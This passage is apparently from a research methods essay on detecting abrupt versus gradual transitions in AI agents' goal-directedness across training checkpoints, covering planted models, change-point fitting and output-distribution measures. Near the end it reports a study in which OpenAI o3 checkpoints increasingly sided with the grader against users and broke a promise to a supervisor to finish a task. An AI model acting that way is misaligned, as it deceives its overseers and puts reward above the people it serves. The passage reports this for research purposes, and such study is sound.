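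Planting a behaviour can also damage a model's other abilities. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared pairs of planted models that showed the target behaviour about equally often. In one pair, one model answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself. A metric could tell such models apart by fluency alone, so planted models also need capability tests. Wang and colleagues found that preference training, which compares better and worse answers, kept models closer to the original than ordinary fine-tuning on examples did.

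They also recommend blending the weights of the original model with those of the fine-tuned one:

blended weights = (1 − *w*) × original weights + *w* × fine-tuned weights

Although blending was used to limit the damage, it could also produce a planted series. The researcher would make many blends with *w* between 0 and 1 and measure the planted behaviour in each. Nine blends with evenly spaced rates of the behaviour would form a smooth series, and blends from only the two ends would form a jump series. A good metric should distinguish the two series without access to their labels.

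If *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* is right that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, success on planted cases shows only that a metric detects the tendency its designers planted.

### Comparing a gradual curve with a step

After the metric has passed these tests, the researcher measures it at widely spaced checkpoints across the whole training run, then uses fresh samples to measure it at closely spaced checkpoints around the steepest rise. The refinement test shows whether the rise stays the same size as the spacing shrinks. Fitting curves makes this judgement less dependent on visual inspection.

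The simplest form of change-point detection fits two flat lines to the scores. It tries every possible break, averages the scores on each side, and keeps the break with the smallest squared error. This method always finds a break, even in the smooth series, so a more useful test is whether a step predicts new data better than a gradual curve does. The slope of a fitted line can't distinguish the two series, because the best straight line through the jump series rises by 0.05 per checkpoint, just as the smooth series does.

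Suppose the researcher fits a line and a step to checkpoints 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 of each series, then uses each fit to predict the remaining checkpoints. In both series, the best-fitting step puts the break between checkpoints 5 and 7. (In the smooth series, a break between 3 and 5 fits equally well and gives similar results.) The fitted data don't determine which side of the break checkpoint 6 is on, so suppose the step assigns it to the lower side.

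| Series | Checkpoints predicted | Squared error of the line | Squared error of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.026 | 0.090 |
| Jump | 2, 4, 8 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Smooth | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Smooth | 2, 4, 8 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

When checkpoint 6 is included, the line has a lower error than the step on the jump series, even though that series is a perfect step. The step's whole error comes from that one checkpoint. Pein and Shah (2021), in *Cross-validation for change-point regression*, proved that this problem can make a standard held-out comparison miss real changes or report extra ones, even when the changes are easy to see. One of their remedies is to use absolute errors, which give large misses less weight. In the example, this narrows the gap, but the line's error is still lower, at 0.27 against 0.30 for the step. Their other remedy is to choose comparison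 points that aren't beside a break. Leaving out checkpoint 6 gives the right result for both series.

With 200 samples per checkpoint, sampling noise would still make the comparison favour the wrong curve roughly one time in ten. The coarse checkpoints also can't distinguish a jump from an 800-step climb that falls between two of them, as in the earlier example. The researcher should therefore run the comparison on the closely spaced checkpoints too.

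A straight line is only one kind of gradual change, so the comparison should include a sigmoid. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (2023) fitted a line, a step and a sigmoid to records of how people and small neural networks came to rely on colour in a task. It compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The sigmoid scored best for both people and networks. The changes may still have been abrupt, since a steep enough sigmoid is practically a step.

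The sigmoid's width is therefore more informative than whether it fits best. With checkpoints 125 steps apart, the curve fitted to the 800-step climb would take roughly 640 steps to go from 10% to 90% of its rise. For a one-step jump, any sigmoid much narrower than 125 steps would fit about equally well, so the researcher could report only an upper limit on the width. Both cases would meet a claim that *q* rises by 0.20 within 1,000 steps, but only the jump would meet a claim that it does so within 200.

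### Repeating the run and checking capability

The researcher should fit these curves to each training run separately, since averaging can smooth out jumps that come at different times. *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models* (2026) shows mathematically that averaging has the same effect on abrupt changes of slope. The useful results to report are the number of runs with a jump and the size and timing of each jump. The dip test can then help show whether the final scores form two clusters.

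Each run also needs its own test of goal pursuit, because training scores may not predict the result. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trained agents to reach goals in an 8 × 8 environment. Success in later tests ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67 across seeds, despite similar performance in training. The seed that scored 0.46 in training scored 0.53 in the test, while another that scored 0.39 in training scored 0.67.

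The capability tests should use the same closely spaced checkpoints as the test of goal-directedness. If the agent's subtask and combining scores stay level while *q* jumps, the checkpoints on either side of the jump have matching capability scores and can be compared directly. But equal scores do not guarantee equal ability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model that both scored 3.5% on school mathematics problems. After further reinforcement learning, the earlier checkpoint reached at most 8.5% and the later one reached 55%, so the later one was evidently better prepared to learn the task.

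This could cause a serious error. If further training brought out an ability that had been building up unseen, *q* might jump even though an earlier capability test had shown no change. One precaution is to give copies of both checkpoints the same short training on the subtasks and compare them again. Similar results would make a hidden difference in ability less likely. Different results would be harder to interpret, since a checkpoint can be ready to learn a skill without already having it. Answer format can also distort accuracy scores. In the same study, all 15 runs with random rewards that finished above 50% accuracy fell below 50% when the scoring accepted only answers in the strict format.

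The last step is to look for an internal change at the same checkpoints and intervene on it, as with the probes. Suppose that erasing a candidate goal representation at checkpoint 6 lowers *q* from 0.90 to 0.60 but leaves the subtask scores intact. This would be good evidence that the representation helps the agent pursue the goal rather than carry out the subtasks. If the same erasure did nothing at checkpoint 5, the agent was probably not yet using the representation, or was using a different one. If the erasure also lowered the subtask scores, that would suggest the representation contributes to capability instead.

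### Searching without choosing a behaviour

This procedure tests only a chosen score, so it would miss a transition in behaviour that the score doesn't measure. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) instead compares everything a model writes before and after a possible break. If the probabilities of the texts differ greatly between the two, the model's behaviour has changed in some way.

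One measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each output's probabilities on the two sides. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no outputs. The invented agent has two possible outputs, so the distance between neighbouring checkpoints is the change in *q*, which is 0.05 throughout the smooth series and 0.30 at the jump.

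Arnold and colleagues mostly used a related measure, the linear dissimilarity, which reflects how well an ideal classifier could tell which side a text came from. If a text has probability *P* on one side and *R* on the other, the measure is half the sum of (*P* − *R*)²/(*P* + *R*) over all texts. Squaring the differences makes small changes nearly disappear. For the invented agent, the measure is 0.12 at the jump and at most 0.01 between neighbours in the smooth series.

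Averaging several checkpoints on each side of a candidate transition reduces the effect of any single unusual checkpoint. With three on each side, the total variation distance in the smooth series is 0.15 at every point where it can be computed. In the jump series, it rises to a peak of 0.30 between checkpoints 5 and 6, then falls. The researcher should look for a peak, because steady drift can also produce a large distance.

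When Arnold and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Mistral model whether various numbers were larger than 42, the distance peaked at 42, as expected, since the right answer changes there. The method also found a less meaningful transition in Pythia models. When the prompt was just a number, their output changed abruptly between 2020 and 2021, probably because these models represent most lower numbers as one token and higher ones as two.

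They also applied the method to Pythia checkpoints saved every 1,000 training steps, generating 1,536 short texts per prompt at each one. Averaged over several checkpoints, the distance peaked at the start of training and again at around 80,000 steps, near the time of a rapid change in the weights of one layer. When they compared only neighbouring checkpoints on very short prompts, they found sharp peaks near 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 steps. But by comparing the checkpoints on either side of each peak, they confirmed that the output had changed at a single checkpoint and then returned almost to what it had been. A claimed transition in goal-directedness should also be checked for a lasting difference between the checkpoints before and after it, since a one-checkpoint disturbance is not a change between two states.

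Some peaks also came at different times for different prompts, so the choice of prompts still matters even though the researcher doesn't choose a behaviour. The method works best with access to the model's token probabilities, though a trained classifier can estimate the distance from text alone.

The distance's main weakness for this purpose is that a peak does not show what changed, since a new writing style, a new skill and a new goal can all produce one. In the later fine-tuning study by Arnold and Lörch, alignment made up only a small part of the total change in behaviour. The distance is therefore best for finding intervals to sweep densely. A flat distance is more informative if the prompts give the agent a chance to pursue the goal, because a large jump in how the agent acts must then change its output.

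### Several measures that break together

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* looked for simultaneous breaks in several measures. It trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to write in the style of Shakespeare, one character at a time, using five training seeds and up to 600 epochs. At each checkpoint, the network generated 30,000 characters. The study split this text into words and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

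It reports that several measures changed together around epochs 230 to 250, while the training and validation losses stayed smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. Correct words, at first scattered almost at random through the text, became more evenly spread, while incorrect words became less evenly spread. The study concludes that agreement between independent measures rules out an artefact of any one metric.

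The measures are much less independent than this suggests, because they all come from the same text. The measure of even spread, for example, counts the correct words in each stretch of 21 words and divides the variance of the counts by their mean. A value of 1 matches random scatter, and a lower value means a more even spread. If each word is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the value is 1 − *p* for correct words and *p* for incorrect ones. As *p* rises smoothly from 0.1 to 0.8, the value falls from 0.9 to 0.2 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.8 for incorrect ones. The reported reversal would therefore occur even if the network improved steadily. This doesn't explain the brief peaks and dips around epoch 240, but it makes the agreement between the measures much weaker evidence of a transition.

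The study's default of always outputting the most probable character could also create a jump. A small change in the probabilities can switch which character is chosen, and all the later text can then change too. Every measure could therefore jump together while the probabilities and the loss changed smoothly. Sampling from the probabilities at every checkpoint would test this.

The study also doesn't compare a step with a gradual curve or examine the network's internals. Its dates for the change vary too, because correct vocabulary grew fastest between steps 250 and 400, well after the supposed break. The five seeds do suggest that the network's writing changed in a repeatable way midway through training, but the evidence that the change was discrete is weak. Either way, a change from fragments to words would be a change in capability rather than goal-directedness.

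This design would be stronger with measures that can fail separately. For the invented agent, these could be the share of correct actions on one set of tasks, the number of measurements the agent takes on another set, and the effect of erasing a goal representation. If all three jumped at the same checkpoint, a flaw in one score or one set of samples would be an unlikely cause.

### The closest existing studies

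A literature search found no study that tracked a measure of goal-directedness over many checkpoints and many training runs, though one may exist. The closest studies each lack part of the design.

Højmark and colleagues come closest in what they measured. They tested four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European Union rules, which served as a control. Its choices changed much less in conflicts between the other authorities, so it had not simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

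They also gave the model a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints had learned the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the trend.

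This is good evidence that the pursuit of one goal grew during training. But four checkpoints are too few to distinguish a jump from a steady climb, and a single run doesn't show how much the result depended on the seed. Extending the study would take a lot of compute, because the main experiment needed 36 fine-tuned copies of every checkpoint. Testing nine checkpoints in each of ten runs would require 3,240 copies. Using only one coding style and one pair of authorities would reduce that to 180, but would support a much narrower claim.

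Alparslan and colleagues had 16 checkpoints, but only one training run, one answer per task and a benchmark in which a model describes what it would do. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers more of training, using 85 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B to track how the model's answers changed when a user disagreed. It is therefore feasible to track a behavioural tendency at many points in training, at least for an open model of that size. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) tracks how small reinforcement-learning agents moved from exploring to confidently choosing actions that served their goal, and describes their planning as emerging progressively. However, its curves are averages, which could hide abrupt changes in individual agents.

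### Reaching a verdict

The table assumes that the metric has passed its planted tests and that the results come from fresh samples. A verdict based on one run applies only to that run. "Smooth change" and "false jump" can describe the same agent, depending on whether the change had looked like a jump on another score.

Some results will not fit any row. If *q* and the capability scores jump together, the researcher should rely on tasks that the agent could already do before the jump. If there are too few of these, the cause remains unknown. A jump in *q* on such tasks could also come from the loss of a rival goal, such as brevity, so the conclusion applies only to the goal that the researcher tested.

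| Share of right actions, *q* | Other scores | Capability at the same checkpoints | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest rise shrinks as checkpoints get closer, and a gradual curve predicts held-out checkpoints better than a step | No score jumps | Level or rising steadily | Smooth change |
| Rises gradually, as above | Whole-task success, or the share of ratings above a cut-off, jumps | Level or rising steadily | False jump |
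| Jumps, and the rise keeps its size as checkpoints get closer | No jump on tasks the agent could already do | Subtask or combining scores jump at the same point | Capability transition |
| Jumps, and the rise keeps its size as checkpoints get closer | The same jump on tasks the agent could already do; erasing a goal representation reverses it without harming subtask scores | Level, including after short extra training | Transition in goal-directedness |
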